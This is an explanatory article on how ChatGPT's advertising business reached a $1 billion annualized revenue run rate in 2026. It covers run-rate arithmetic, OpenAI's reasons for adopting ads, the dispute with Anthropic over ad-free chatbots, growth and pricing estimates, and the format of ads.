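# How ChatGPT advertising reached a $1 billion annualized revenue run rate

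## What did OpenAI announce, and what does a $1 billion run rate mean?

OpenAI, the American artificial intelligence company, began showing ads in ChatGPT on February 9, 2026. ChatGPT is the company's chatbot, which uses a computer model to reply to questions and requests that people type. OpenAI now places a labeled ad below some of those replies. The ads were first shown to logged-in adults in the United States, and OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) called the effort a test. Less than seven months later, the company said that ads were bringing in revenue at a pace of $1 billion a year.

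### The announcement of August 31, 2026

OpenAI announced in *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026), a short post on its website, that its ads business had reached "$1 billion in annualized revenue run rate" less than 200 days after launch. Tens of thousands of advertisers were using it, and ads were on sale in more than 40 countries. Later that day, OpenAI planned to open Ads Manager, its online tool for buying and managing ads, to advertisers across India, Europe, the Middle East and North Africa. Businesses there could then buy ads without a salesperson or an agency, which is known as self-serve advertising. American businesses had been able to use the tool since May. OpenAI added that small and medium-sized businesses had become "a material share" of its ads business, but gave no percentage.

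According to Digiday's *OpenAI’s ChatGPT ads business hits $1 billion run rate* (2026), OpenAI launched ads in 31 European markets earlier in August, at first through selected agencies, and on August 31 began letting eligible advertisers in those markets buy directly. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI says its ad business has already hit $1B in annualized revenue* (2026) described an expansion to more than 40 new countries, but OpenAI's number includes every country where its sales team and partners were selling ads, including the United States.

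If OpenAI counted its "less than 200 days" from the start of the American test on February 9, the business crossed the threshold by August 27, at least a few days before the public heard of it on August 31. Rijo (2026) reported in *OpenAI's David Dugan says ChatGPT ads passed a $1bn run rate* that Dave Dugan, who runs OpenAI's ad sales, used a slightly stronger verb on LinkedIn, writing that the business had "surpassed" the mark.

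### ChatGPT's plans, and which of them carry ads

OpenAI offers several ChatGPT plans. The US prices below are as of October 10, 2026, and come from IntuitionLabs' *ChatGPT Plans 2026* (2026).

| Plan | US price per month | Ads |
|---|---|---|
| Free | $0 | Yes, unless the user accepts tighter limits |
| Go | $8 | Yes |
| Plus | $20 | No |
| Pro | From $100 | No |
| Business, Enterprise, Edu | Varies | No |

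ChatGPT shows ads on the Free plan and on Go, the cheapest subscription, but not on Plus. OpenAI's *What is ChatGPT Go?* lists unlimited everyday text chats for both Free and Go users, so the $8 for Go mostly buys higher limits on things like image generation, file uploads and data analysis. OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT* describes a setting that lets Free users remove ads in exchange for fewer messages and the loss of some tools, such as image generation. Go subscribers cannot use that setting, so to avoid ads they must either upgrade to Plus or return to Free and turn it on.

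OpenAI also reported more than 1 billion weekly active users (people who use ChatGPT at least once in a given week). This figure includes subscribers to the ad-free plans, people in countries where OpenAI does not yet sell ads, and users under 18, who the company says do not see ads. Free users make up the vast majority of the total, so the potential audience for ads is very large, but OpenAI did not say in the announcement how many people actually see them.

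### Impressions, clicks and conversions

OpenAI uses the standard terms of online advertising. Suppose a shop that sells hiking boots buys ads in ChatGPT. Each time OpenAI shows a user one of the shop's ads, that is an impression. If the user selects the ad and goes to the shop's website, that is a click. If the user then does what the shop wanted and buys a pair of boots, that is a conversion. Other advertisers may count a sign-up or a request for a quote as a conversion.

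Say the shop spends $300, gets 10,000 impressions and 100 clicks, and sells five pairs of boots. OpenAI's *Measure Results*, the help page for its reporting tools, defines the ratios that advertisers watch:

- The click-through rate (CTR) is the share of impressions that lead to a click. Here it is 100 ÷ 10,000, or 1%.
- The cost per click (CPC) is $300 ÷ 100, or $3.
- The CPM is the price of a thousand impressions (the M stands for *mille*, Latin for thousand). Here it is $300 ÷ 10, or $30.

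These numbers are invented, though the $3 is plausible. OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT: The Basics* recommends that advertisers who pay by the click start with a maximum bid of $3 to $5.

CPM equals CPC times CTR times 1,000, which in the example is $3 × 0.01 × 1,000 = $30. If twice as many people clicked and the price per click stayed the same, OpenAI would earn $60 per thousand impressions. A company that sells clicks therefore has a financial reason to show ads that people want to click.

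OpenAI bills for impressions or for valid clicks. Even when an advertiser asks the system to look for likely buyers, the click-billed version of that service charges for clicks, not sales. In the example, OpenAI's revenue therefore includes the $300 the shop pays for ads but not the value of the boots. At $180 a pair, the shop would take in $900, three times what it spent. This matches the "3x return on ad spend" that OpenAI reported for one online retailer in its August post. OpenAI chose that retailer, so the result doesn't show what a typical advertiser gets.

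### How the arithmetic of a run rate works

An annualized revenue run rate is the revenue from a short recent period, scaled up to a full year. A business that took in $83.3 million last month has a run rate of 12 × $83.3 million, or about $1 billion. That works out to about $19 million a week, or $2.7 million a day. At the boot shop's prices, OpenAI would earn $2.7 million from roughly 900,000 clicks or 90 million impressions.

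The multiplication assumes that revenue will stay the same for twelve months, which nobody expects. AdExchanger's *ChatGPT Ads Hit A $1 Billion Run Rate* gives the example of an ice cream brand that projects its annual revenue from July, when sales are unusually high. For a young business that grows every month, the run rate is more likely to be too low. AdExchanger considers the measure useful for OpenAI's ads for that reason. The argument is reasonable, but it assumes continued growth, which a run rate doesn't measure.

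The run rate also depends on the period used to calculate it. For example, a business might have brought in $16 million, $18 million, $20 million and $22 million over its last four weeks, with sales also varying from day to day.

| Period chosen | Revenue in it | Multiplied by | Run rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last four weeks | $76 million | 13 | $988 million |
| Last week | $22 million | 52 | $1.14 billion |
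| Busiest day of last week | $4 million | 365 | $1.46 billion |
| Quietest day of last week | $2.5 million | 365 | $913 million |

An honest accountant could arrive at any of these figures. When revenue is climbing, a shorter window generally gives a higher figure because it leaves out earlier, weaker weeks. It is also more sensitive to chance, since a holiday or one large campaign can change a day's revenue by a much larger percentage than a month's. The length of the month matters too. A business that earns a constant $2.74 million a day has a run rate of $1.02 billion if it multiplies revenue from a 31-day month by twelve, but only $921 million if it uses a 28-day February.

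This matters for OpenAI's later figures. Sarah Friar, the chief financial officer, put the ads business's run rate at $2 billion before the holiday season and $3 billion after Cyber Monday, the online shopping day on November 30. EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026) noted that the $3 billion figure may reflect a seasonal peak.

Companies have no common rule for calculating annualized revenue. In *Anthropic’s Revenue Growth Suggests OpenAI Is Overvalued*, Peers describes it as, loosely, the last month's revenue times 12, and complains that it isn't quite what investors need to know. OpenAI annualizes its total revenue by multiplying four weeks of revenue by 13, according to reporting by The Information summarized in The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic before the IPO*. Anthropic, which makes the rival chatbot Claude, multiplies 28 days of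 usage-based sales by 13 and a month of subscription revenue by 12, then adds the results, according to Karen Kwok in a Reuters Breakingviews passage quoted in Willison (2026).

### A pace of $1 billion is not $1 billion earned

By August 31 OpenAI had collected only a fraction of $1 billion from ads. Digiday assumed steady growth and estimated about $330 million for the first eight months of the year, which matches monthly revenue rising in a straight line from zero at the start of January to $83 million at the end of August. That is probably too high, because OpenAI showed no ads until February 9. Starting the line on that date gives about $280 million. Revenue also grew more slowly at first. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the American pilot had reached a pace of $100 million a year in just under two months, well under half of what steady growth toward $1 billion would have produced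 by then. Assuming slower growth up to that point and faster growth after it lowers the total to around $225 million. These estimates rest on two or three data points, and OpenAI has published no total to check them against.

The $2.5 billion in ad revenue that OpenAI told investors to expect for 2026 also can't be compared directly with a run rate, because it is a total for the calendar year, including the slow early months.

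The abbreviation ARR, which Dugan used when speaking to Digiday, can also cause confusion. It commonly stands for "annual recurring revenue", and Axios used the full phrase in its April report. The term comes from subscription businesses, where customers have signed up to keep paying, whereas advertisers who bid for clicks can stop at any time. OpenAI's own post used "annualized revenue run rate", which is more accurate.

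### What OpenAI left out

OpenAI did not say what period its figure was based on, and it did not publish a monthly amount. The $83 million in much of the coverage is the trade press's own division of $1 billion by twelve. Digiday stated as fact that the run rate came from multiplying current monthly revenue by twelve, but Rijo found no monthly number from either OpenAI or Dugan. If OpenAI did use a month, it was either July, the last full calendar month before the late-August post, or a rolling window that ran into August. If it applied its company-wide method, the underlying amount was about $77 million over four weeks. That is nearly the same daily pace as $83 million a month, so the trade press's number is a fair approximation unless OpenAI used a much shorter period, such as its best week.

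It is also unclear from the August post whether the $1 billion includes money kept by OpenAI's partners. Many advertisers buy through agencies and technology firms, and OpenAI says it works with more than 50 technology and measurement partners. Some of these may keep part of what the advertiser pays. If a partner kept 10% of a $100 order, OpenAI could record $100 as revenue and treat the $10 as an expense, or it could record $90. OpenAI has used both methods elsewhere, so its other accounting does not show which one applies here. According to The Decoder's summary, it reports revenue before deducting the 20% that goes to Microsoft, but counts only its own 20% cut of sales that Microsoft makes through its Azure cloud service.

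OpenAI's post did not say whether the $1 billion run rate included the free ad credits that the company had given many advertisers over the preceding months. Counting them would have inflated the figure. OpenAI told AdExchanger that the run rate excludes the credits and reflects only what advertisers actually spent.

OpenAI also did not say whether the ads make a profit. A run rate measures revenue, before any costs. OpenAI as a whole had an operating loss of $12.3 billion on sales of $6.7 billion in the second quarter of 2026, according to SiliconANGLE, and it has not said how much of either came from ads. Answering questions from hundreds of millions of people who pay little or nothing costs far more than choosing and displaying ads, and to calculate the ads' profit, OpenAI would have to decide how much of that larger cost to charge to them.

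## Why did OpenAI start selling ads?

OpenAI ran ChatGPT for more than three years before showing ads. Subscriptions, sales to businesses and investors' money covered the cost of free users. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, said several times that he preferred to run it without ads. His public position softened during 2025, while OpenAI hired people to build an ads business and forecast large revenues from free users.

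### Altman's "last resort" remark

On May 1, 2024, Altman told more than a thousand students at Harvard's Memorial Church that he hated ads, calling this a "personal bias". Harvard Magazine (2024) covered the event. He said ads had given the early internet a business model, but they "fundamentally misalign" a user's incentives with those of the company providing the service. He found combining ads with AI "uniquely unsettling". MediaPost's *Meta Ad Veteran David Dugan To Head OpenAI Ads Team* quotes him as saying he thought of ads "as a last resort for us for a business model".

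Tubefilter's *OpenAI’s CEO said ads were a “last resort” business model* (2026) dates Altman's talk to October 2024. That looks like a mistake, because DT Next's *For whose sake*, an essay reprinted from The New York Times, places the same remarks in Memorial Church in the spring. According to Tubefilter, instead of ads, Altman wanted rich people to keep paying for OpenAI's products while people who couldn't afford to pay used ChatGPT for free.

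Ads were still an option as a last resort, and Altman had left that option open before. B&T's *AI Has Put World In Danger, But We Might Take Ads*, published when Google's chatbot was still called Bard, reported that he "wouldn't say never" to ads and thought they might be a plausible solution for people who had no other way to get access. OpenAI made much the same argument when it announced ads in 2026.

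### Planning and hiring in 2025

OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, told the Financial Times in December 2024 that the company was considering ads, then clarified that it had "no active plans" for them. Three months later Ben Thompson, who writes a newsletter on the technology business, pressed Altman about ads in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman*. Thompson thought OpenAI was already late to start selling them. He doubted that most people would ever pay for software, however useful. Advertisers pay for ads, so a company can earn money from everyone who uses its product, and more as they use it more. People also tell ChatGPT a great deal about what they want, which would make it easy to choose relevant ads.

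Altman said he hoped to avoid ads but was "not opposed". He was more excited about charging a lot of money for an automated software engineer than about making "some number of dimes" from advertising. As an alternative to ads, he suggested that OpenAI might collect a commission of around 2% when someone bought something they found through Deep Research, ChatGPT's tool for longer research tasks, but said it would never take money to change where a product appeared.

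The invented boot shop spent $300 on ads and sold $900 worth of boots. A 2% commission on those sales would have earned OpenAI $18, compared with $300 from the ads. OpenAI could also collect commissions on products that nobody had advertised, but it would need almost 17 times as many sales to match the ad revenue.

In May 2025 OpenAI hired Fidji Simo, then chief executive of the grocery delivery company Instacart, to run its products and business operations (Kahn, 2025). Simo had previously run the Facebook app at Meta, which makes nearly all its money from ads. She started in August, and by late September she was meeting candidates, some of them former Facebook colleagues, to lead a team that would bring ads to ChatGPT, according to *OpenAI is looking for an ads chief* (Heath, 2025). The new leader would also oversee subscriptions and OpenAI's other revenue.

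By October Altman sounded much warmer about ads. Search Engine Land's *Sam Altman’s ChatGPT pivot* quotes him telling Stratechery that he loved Instagram's ads and had bought "a bunch of stuff" through them, while other online ads had always felt "sort of like a tax". He now thought OpenAI could probably design an ad product that was a net benefit to users, though he didn't yet know what it would be. These comments didn't address his objection at Harvard, which was about what ads do to a company's incentives.

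### Most users pay nothing, and every answer costs money

When Mark Zuckerberg brought Facebook to Stanford, he told the student newspaper that he might sell ads one day but could wait because the service was so cheap to run, according to the New York Times essay. OpenAI was never in that position. A social network mostly sends out posts and pictures that its users have already made, but ChatGPT computes each reply afresh on expensive chips, so every additional free message adds to OpenAI's costs.

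Most ChatGPT users don't pay for it. In late 2025, about 5% of weekly users had a paid subscription, and OpenAI expected 8.5% to have one by 2030, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expects to Have 220 Million Paid Subscribers by 2030*. ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users at around that time, so about 40 million subscribed and 760 million paid nothing. Even if that forecast is right, more than nine in ten users will still be on the free plan in 2030.

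OpenAI nevertheless projected that it would earn a total of $110 billion from free users through 2030. The Information, which reported the projection, noted that the figure presumably includes revenue from shopping as well as ads. In September 2025, four months before OpenAI announced ads, The Decoder (2025) wrote that the money would come from sources like shopping commissions "or possibly advertising". OpenAI had therefore included the revenue in its forecasts before it had publicly settled on how to earn it. Axios reported that by April 2026 OpenAI was telling investors to expect $100 billion from ads alone in 2030, nearly as much as the earlier projection for all five years.

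Roughly three-quarters of the money in the older projection was to come in 2029 and 2030. The Decoder's yearly figures, which combine free users with new products, rise from about $2 billion in 2026 to about $60 billion in 2030.

OpenAI had at first projected average revenue of only $2 per free user in 2026 and $15 in 2030. A Plus subscriber in the United States pays $240 a year, as much as 120 free users would bring in at $2 each, which helps to explain Altman's remark about dimes. But $2 from each of 760 million people would still total $1.5 billion, and none of them would have to pay for a subscription.

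OpenAI needed the money. In the first half of 2025, it had revenue of about $4.3 billion and burned $2.5 billion in cash, largely on developing AI and running ChatGPT, according to *OpenAI projects 220 million paying ChatGPT users by 2030, The Information reports* (Sultan, 2025). ChatGPT's revenue was growing faster than OpenAI had planned, but The Information reported that the company expected its computing costs to rise even faster. OpenAI projected that it would burn $115 billion from 2025 through 2029, about $80 billion more than it had expected.

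### The announcement of January 16, 2026

ChatGPT's ads arrived after a delay of months, according to PPC Land (2026). On December 2, 2025, as rivals were catching up, OpenAI had declared a "code red", an order to concentrate on improving ChatGPT. It announced its decision to sell ads on January 16, 2026, in *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026), a post by Simo, and said it would start testing them in the United States within weeks. On the same day, OpenAI brought the Go plan, already on sale in 171 countries, to American users.

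The post set out five principles:

- Mission alignment
- Answer independence
- Conversation privacy
- Choice and control
- Long-term value

On X, Simo singled out answer independence, the promise that ads do not influence what ChatGPT says, as the most important.

OpenAI publicly justified ads as a way to widen access to AI. Simo wrote that access to powerful AI would shape whether the technology spread opportunity or deepened existing divides, and that ads would let more people use ChatGPT for free or with looser limits. Five days later, at the World Economic Forum in Davos, Friar also argued that OpenAI needed "a strong business model" to bring AI to the wider population because its mission was "not for the benefit of humanity who can pay", according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI CFO Defends Ads in ChatGPT as ‘Strong Business Model’* (2026). Altman was blunter, writing in a post quoted by Tom's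 Guide's *'People want to use a lot of AI* that many people "want to use a lot of AI and don’t want to pay".

Others thought OpenAI was short of money. Olson's *ChatGPT Is Starting to Look a Lot Like Facebook* (2026) pointed out that OpenAI had burned about $8 billion in 2025, and took the speed of the reversal as a sign of financial pressure. Bloomberg's *OpenAI to Test Targeted Ads in ChatGPT, Stepping Up Revenue Push* (2026) connected the decision to an effort to diversify revenue before a possible public offering. Google could also take the market first if OpenAI waited. Google had said two days earlier that it had no current plans for ads in its Gemini chatbot app, but Fortune (2026) noted that it was already selling them in the AI summaries above its search results.

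Friar's access argument is a good reason to have some ads, since somebody has to pay for free users. But OpenAI's forecasts suggest that it also wanted to earn much more than those users cost. According to The Decoder, the company expected gross margins on free users to reach 80 to 85%, about what Meta earns on its ads. At that margin, serving free users would take 15 to 20 cents of each dollar they brought in. The rest could go toward training new models, building data centers and eventually making a profit.

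OpenAI began testing ads in the United States on February 9. It said again that day that keeping its free and low-cost plans fast and reliable requires "significant infrastructure", and that ads would help fund it.

### Anthropic's promise and the Super Bowl commercials

Anthropic had already argued against ads in chatbots. On February 4, its *Claude is a space to think* promised that Claude would stay free of ads, including sponsored links beside conversations and product placements in replies. Its main argument, like Altman's in 2024, was about incentives. If a user mentions trouble sleeping, an assistant without ads would look into possible causes, such as stress or habits. An assistant that depends on ads would also consider whether the conversation is a chance to sell something. The two aims will often agree, but when they don't, the user may be unable to tell which one shaped the advice.

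That argument is strongest against ads that affect the answers, which OpenAI had ruled out. Anthropic also objected to ads that stay separate from the answers, arguing that they give a company a reason to keep people chatting when the most useful conversation may be a short one. It added that ad-supported products have tended to blur their original boundaries once managers have revenue targets to meet. OpenAI had said in January that it does not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT, but the incentive remains because longer conversations offer more places to show ads.

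Anthropic made four commercials, titled "Deception", "Betrayal", "Treachery" and "Violation", none of which named OpenAI. It planned to run two of them during the Super Bowl on February 8, the day before OpenAI's ad test began. Tom's Guide's *'So clearly dishonest'* (2026) describes one in which a young man asks a muscular trainer how to get a six-pack quickly. The trainer talks like a chatbot, asks for personal details, and then promotes shoe insoles with a discount code. Goldman's *OpenAI vs. Anthropic Super Bowl ad clash* (2026) reports that all four ended with the line "Ads are coming to AI. But not to Claude."

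Altman replied on X the same day that Anthropic made its promise. He admitted that he had laughed, but called the commercials "clearly dishonest" because OpenAI's principles forbade what they showed. He was right on that point, since OpenAI planned to put labeled ads below the reply, while the trainer's plug in the commercial was part of the advice. He also wrote that more people used ChatGPT for free in Texas than used Claude in the whole United States, and that "Anthropic serves an expensive product to rich people." Kate Rouch, OpenAI's marketing chief, responded to the commercials' titles by writing, "Real betrayal isn't ads. It's control," in a post quoted by Ars Technica's *OpenAI is hoppin' mad about Anthropic's new Super Bowl TV ads* (2026).

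Altman's line about rich people was unfair, since Claude has a free version too. Paying customers fund it, which is roughly the arrangement Altman had described at Harvard. Anthropic can do this more easily because it has far fewer users and a strong business with large companies. Without ads, OpenAI would have had to keep subsidizing most of its more than 800 million users, give them less, or persuade many more to subscribe.

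Each company defended the policy that suited its own customers. Ads let OpenAI earn income from a huge free audience that had been a cost. Anthropic would probably have earned much less from ads and might have put off businesses that trust Claude with confidential work, so it lost little revenue by promising not to run them. The promise also made for a memorable commercial. Anthropic has its own incentive to encourage heavier use of Claude, since it charges some customers by usage, but those customers see the bill and can decide whether the work was worth it.

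Like Altman in 2024, Anthropic did not rule out ads permanently. It wrote that it would be open about its reasons if it ever needed to revisit the decision.

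## How fast has ad revenue grown since February 2026?

ChatGPT's ad business grew from nothing to a pace of $100 million a year in about six weeks, then to $1 billion in about five more months. It reached $2 billion at most three months later. In early December OpenAI reported a pace of $3 billion, but that was just after Cyber Monday, and the pace in an ordinary week is probably much lower.

All four run rates in the table come from OpenAI, and Friar gave the last two in the same appearance. Most of the launch dates come from trade publications because OpenAI's own updates include few exact dates.

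| Date in 2026 | Run rate | Where ads were running |
|---|---|---|
| February 9 | – | United States |
| March 26 | $100 million | United States, with pilots announced for Canada, Australia and New Zealand |
| June 6 | – | United Kingdom added |
| July | – | Japan and South Korea added |
| By August 11 | – | Mexico and Brazil added, for a total of nine countries |
| August 24 | – | Germany, Austria and Switzerland added |
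| Late August | – | Rest of the 31 new European markets added, and probably India |
| August 31 | $1 billion | More than 40 countries |
| September 24 | – | 63 listed countries |
| Before the holidays | $2 billion | – |
| After Cyber Monday (November 30) | $3 billion | – |

### How many countries have ChatGPT ads?

OpenAI announced pilots in Canada, Australia and New Zealand on March 26 but had not yet started them. In a LinkedIn post that Rijo quotes, Dugan wrote that ads were live only in the United States when he joined in early April. On May 7 OpenAI named five more countries. Ads launched in the United Kingdom on June 6, in Japan and South Korea in July, and in Mexico and Brazil in August, bringing the total to nine countries, according to PPC Land (2026).

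OpenAI's largest expansion came at the end of August, when it added 31 European markets. *ChatGPT knackt mit Werbung die Milliardenmarke* (Hesse, 2026) dates the start in Germany, Austria and Switzerland to August 24. The 31 new markets and the nine earlier ones make 40, the number Dugan used, while OpenAI said "over 40". India, where businesses could buy ads directly from August 31, would be the 41st.

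In December, EconoTimes reported a much higher number, saying that ChatGPT had expanded to 89 countries in August. That is almost certainly wrong as a count of countries with ads, because Rijo found only 63 on OpenAI's list on September 24. EconoTimes may have attached a newer count to the older milestone. The number doesn't match ChatGPT's overall availability either, since OpenAI was already selling the Go plan in 171 countries in January.

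The list grew by about 22 countries in less than four weeks. Many of them may be in the Middle East and North Africa, where OpenAI opened self-serve buying on August 31. But a longer list doesn't mean that people in every country see ads equally often. Similarweb's *How ChatGPT Ads Are Reshaping Paid Search*, which uses the company's estimates of online activity, found that ad frequency rose at about the same rate in the United States, Canada and Australia between April and June, while ads hardly appeared in Japan until June.

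### From $100 million to $2 billion

An OpenAI spokesperson told Reuters on March 26 that the American pilot had passed $100 million in annualized revenue within six weeks of launch (Babu, 2026, *OpenAI's US ad pilot exceeds $100 million in annualized revenue*). OpenAI announced the $1 billion run rate 158 days later. A tenfold increase is about 3.3 doublings, so revenue doubled every 47 or 48 days on average, or grew about 55% a month. OpenAI had crossed each mark a few days before announcing it, but using the earlier dates hardly changes the result.

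Growth may have varied widely around that average. OpenAI gave no run rate between March and August, and the business changed considerably in those months. Until May, for example, American businesses could not buy ads through Ads Manager.

The next doubling is harder to date because EconoTimes, reporting Friar's remarks, says only that the run rate was $2 billion "before the holiday period". If she meant the day before Thanksgiving, November 25, the doubling took 86 days and monthly growth had fallen to about 27%. If she meant the start of November, it took 62 days and monthly growth was about 40%. Growth slowed in either case. Had the run rate kept doubling every 47 or 48 days, it would have been about $3.5 billion on the day before Thanksgiving, which is higher than even the Cyber Monday figure.

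In dollars, though, growth sped up. OpenAI's daily ad revenue rose from about $0.3 million in March to $2.7 million in August, a gain of roughly $2.5 million in 158 days. Daily revenue then rose by another $2.7 million in 86 days or fewer. Percentage growth nearly always falls as a business gets bigger, so a slower doubling doesn't by itself indicate trouble. The timing is more notable, because percentage growth slowed just after OpenAI had opened most of Europe to ads. Either the new countries brought in little money at first or growth in the older ones slowed considerably. OpenAI hasn't published the revenue by country needed to tell which.

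The climb to $1 billion was still very fast. Google's ad business took roughly four years to reach the same pace, according to PYMNTS's *ChatGPT Ads Hit $1 Billion Faster Than Google Ever Did*. WPP Media, an ad-buying company cited by Axios (2026), calls advertising in AI search the fastest-growing ad format in history, although that category also includes Google's AI products. The comparison with Google's early ad business is not very fair, because Google was still building its audience when it began selling ads, and many advertisers had never bought an online ad. OpenAI already had more than 800 million weekly users, and it could sell to companies with large online ad budgets and dedicated staff to spend them.

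### The Cyber Monday figure

A run rate of $3 billion equals $8.2 million a day, compared with $5.5 million at the earlier $2 billion rate. If Friar calculated the new rate by multiplying Cyber Monday's revenue by 365, the extra $1 billion reflects only $2.7 million of additional sales on a single day.

EconoTimes doesn't report what period she used, but the dates make a long one unlikely. If OpenAI had used its usual four-week method, reaching $3 billion on November 30 would have required about $230 million in ad sales over the previous 28 days. At the $2 billion pace, the 23 days before Thanksgiving would have brought in $126 million. OpenAI would then have needed to sell the remaining $104 million in the five days from Thanksgiving through Cyber Monday, at almost $21 million a day, nearly four times the normal amount. That seems implausible because many of its advertisers are software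 companies and banks, which have less to gain from a shopping holiday than retailers do.

The figure therefore probably comes from Cyber Monday alone or a few days around it. Under OpenAI's usual method, one $8.2 million day in an otherwise ordinary four weeks would have raised the run rate only from $2 billion to $2.03 billion.

Some of the increase may last. Advertisers who tried ChatGPT for the holidays could keep buying, and the business was already growing. If it kept doubling every 86 days, revenue without the holiday boost would reach an annualized $3 billion in mid-January. A run rate of about $3 billion in late January, after the shopping season, would be much better evidence of growth than the early December figure.

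### How many people saw ads in March?

OpenAI could have increased its ad revenue by showing ads to more people, showing each person more ads, or charging more for each ad. It has never published a breakdown, so the evidence comes from a few remarks by its spokespeople and from firms that estimate ad activity using panels of users.

In March, OpenAI could still show ads to many more people. Its spokesperson told Reuters that roughly 85% of users were eligible to see ads, but fewer than 20% saw them each day. Campaign Asia's *OpenAI’s ChatGPT Ads trial surpasses $100 million in six weeks* specifies that these figures cover American users of the Free and Go tiers, and describes the 20% as a share of eligible users. The Reuters wording could also mean a share of all users, but the difference is small, since 20% of eligible users is 17% of all users.

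EMARKETER's *OpenAI’s ChatGPT ads hit $100 million in annualized revenues, but doubts remain* applies the 85% to an estimated 94.7 million American users, which gives about 80 million eligible people. Fewer than 16 million of them would have seen an ad on a given day. This is a rough upper limit because the 94.7 million appears to include people on ad-free plans.

The share of eligible people who saw an ad each day may have been much lower than 20%. A $100 million run rate is about $274,000 a day. Similarweb puts the price early in the pilot at around $60 per thousand impressions, so $274,000 would buy about 4.6 million impressions. Even if each impression went to a different person, the ads would have reached less than 6% of the 80 million eligible people. Either the daily share was far below 20% or OpenAI was already selling many impressions for much less than $60 per thousand.

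The market research firm Sensor Tower found that the share of American users seeing ads rose more than 50-fold in six weeks, Insider Intelligence's *As Ads Come to ChatGPT, AI’s Promise as a Purchase Driver Grows* (2026) reported in April. If the share was 20% at the end of that period, it had been at most 0.4% at the beginning. OpenAI was planning to bring ads to every American on the Free and Go tiers, according to EMARKETER, which cites The Information.

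### More ads per hour of use

Americans using ChatGPT's mobile app also saw about twice as many ads per hour in July as in April, according to Sensor Tower figures in EMARKETER's *ChatGPT’s ad inventory expands, attracts big brands despite basic ad tools*. PPC Land reported that the hourly rate was 163% higher in August than in April.

The average number of ads per hour rises when OpenAI starts showing ads to people who had seen none or shows more ads to people who already see them. Sensor Tower's figures don't separate these two effects, but they suggest that more frequent ads were a major cause of revenue growth. If revenue grew at a constant percentage rate from March to August, it rose about sixfold between mid-April and mid-August. The 2.6-fold rise in ads per hour would explain more of that growth than everything else combined, which would account for a factor of about 2.2. This calculation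 assumes that American mobile users are typical of all users, which may not be right.

Similarweb found a similar trend on desktop computers in the United States, where the share of ChatGPT responses with an ad rose from 14% in May to 26% in June. Adthena, a firm that tracks search advertising, later found ads on 24.7% of its American samples. But PPC Land reported that Adthena's June data included no ads in 169,560 samples from the United Kingdom, where ads had been live since June 6. Adthena may have missed them because of how it collected the samples. According to Similarweb, about two-thirds of ChatGPT ads appear only after a user's second prompt or later, so a test that asks only one question would miss most of them.

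Similarweb avoids that problem by tracking real users' conversations, but it sells its ad data and hasn't disclosed the size of its panel. The evidence supports the direction of the change much better than the exact percentages.

### New countries, more advertisers and falling prices

Nearly all of the first $1 billion must have come from the nine countries where ads launched before the 31 European markets. EMARKETER's *OpenAI's $1 billion ad run rate* (2026) lists those markets among the reasons for the growth, but their first confirmed launches came on August 24, and OpenAI had passed $1 billion by August 27 if it counted from the American launch. Advertisers there could also buy only through selected agencies at first. Most of the money probably came from the United States, where ads launched at least two months before every other country except the first three pilots. OpenAI said in August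 that advertisers outside the United States made up a growing share of revenue, but didn't give the figure. That share is based on where advertisers are located, so it can include a French company's ads aimed at Americans.

European ad sales had much more time to add to the second billion dollars of the annualized run rate than to the first. Offering ads in more countries should have helped in the autumn, although the run rate grew more slowly in percentage terms than before.

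The number of advertisers grew faster than revenue, from just over 600 in March to tens of thousands in August. Average spending per advertiser therefore fell, from about $167,000 a year in March to no more than $50,000 in August if "tens of thousands" means at least 20,000. Small businesses joining through Ads Manager would explain this fall. Their spending may matter less than the variety of ads they bring. OpenAI tries to show ads that suit the conversation, and with 600 advertisers it would often have had nothing suitable for someone asking about accounting software for dentists, for example. Similarweb links the jump in ad frequency between May and June to the opening of Ads Manager on May 5. The growth in advertisers therefore partly explains the growth in ads per user, so the two are not entirely separate causes of revenue growth.

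Higher prices probably did not drive the growth. OpenAI began by charging about $60 per thousand impressions and then let advertisers pay by the click. By August, most campaigns were using per-click pricing and bidding based on results. Similarweb estimated that the click-through rate was 0.50% in June, down from 0.68% in May. At the June rate, OpenAI's recommended starting bids of $3 to $5 a click would bring in only $15 to $25 per thousand impressions. These are maximum bids, so actual prices may be lower, though advertisers in expensive fields such as insurance may bid much more.

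If the average price fell from $60 to around $20 per thousand impressions, OpenAI needed about 30 times as many impressions to earn ten times as much revenue. At $20, a $1 billion annualized run rate requires around 137 million paid impressions a day, compared with 4.6 million in March at $60.

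## What do the ads look like, and who sees them?

For most of 2026, an ad in ChatGPT was a small card below a reply, with a picture, a couple of lines of text and a link. OpenAI tries to keep these cards out of certain conversations, such as those about a user's illness. Since August it has also been testing other formats, including one in which the user chats with an advertiser's AI agent.

### The standard ad

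A standard ad has six parts, according to OpenAI: the advertiser's name, its logo, a headline, a description, an image and a landing page, the web page that opens when someone selects the ad. The marketing agency AccuraCast says the headline can have up to 50 characters and the description up to 100, about one ordinary sentence in total. OpenAI labels the ad as sponsored and separates it visually from ChatGPT's reply.

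When the test began in February, OpenAI illustrated it with a conversation about planning a potluck. Below ChatGPT's tips is a sponsored card from Heirloom Groceries for a La Mesa Roja Enchilada Kit, with its price and cooking time. A note says that ads do not influence ChatGPT's answers and that chats stay private. OpenAI's *Advertise in ChatGPT*, a page for potential advertisers, has a similar example in which an ad for a cedar privacy panel follows a conversation about building a backyard fence.

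The potluck host can ignore the ad. ChatGPT doesn't have access to ads by default, so it couldn't identify the kit if the host asked whether "that kit" would feed ten people. To ask about the kit, the host has to open the ad's menu and select "Ask ChatGPT", which adds the ad to the conversation. From the same menu, users can hide the ad, report it or find out why they are seeing it, according to OpenAI's FAQ for users. The ad may be in a different language from the chat, because OpenAI also considers the user's location and language settings.

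Most ChatGPT replies have no ads. SE Ranking, a search marketing company, collected responses to 50,006 commercial prompts in the United States on July 23 and found ads on 12,974 of them, or 26%, according to Search Engine Journal. That matches Similarweb's June estimate for American desktop users, although that estimate was not limited to commercial questions.

### Which users see ads

OpenAI applies the same plan limits abroad as in the United States. Its *ChatGPT Ads expands across Europe* (2026) says that only Free and Go users in the 31 new European markets would see ads.

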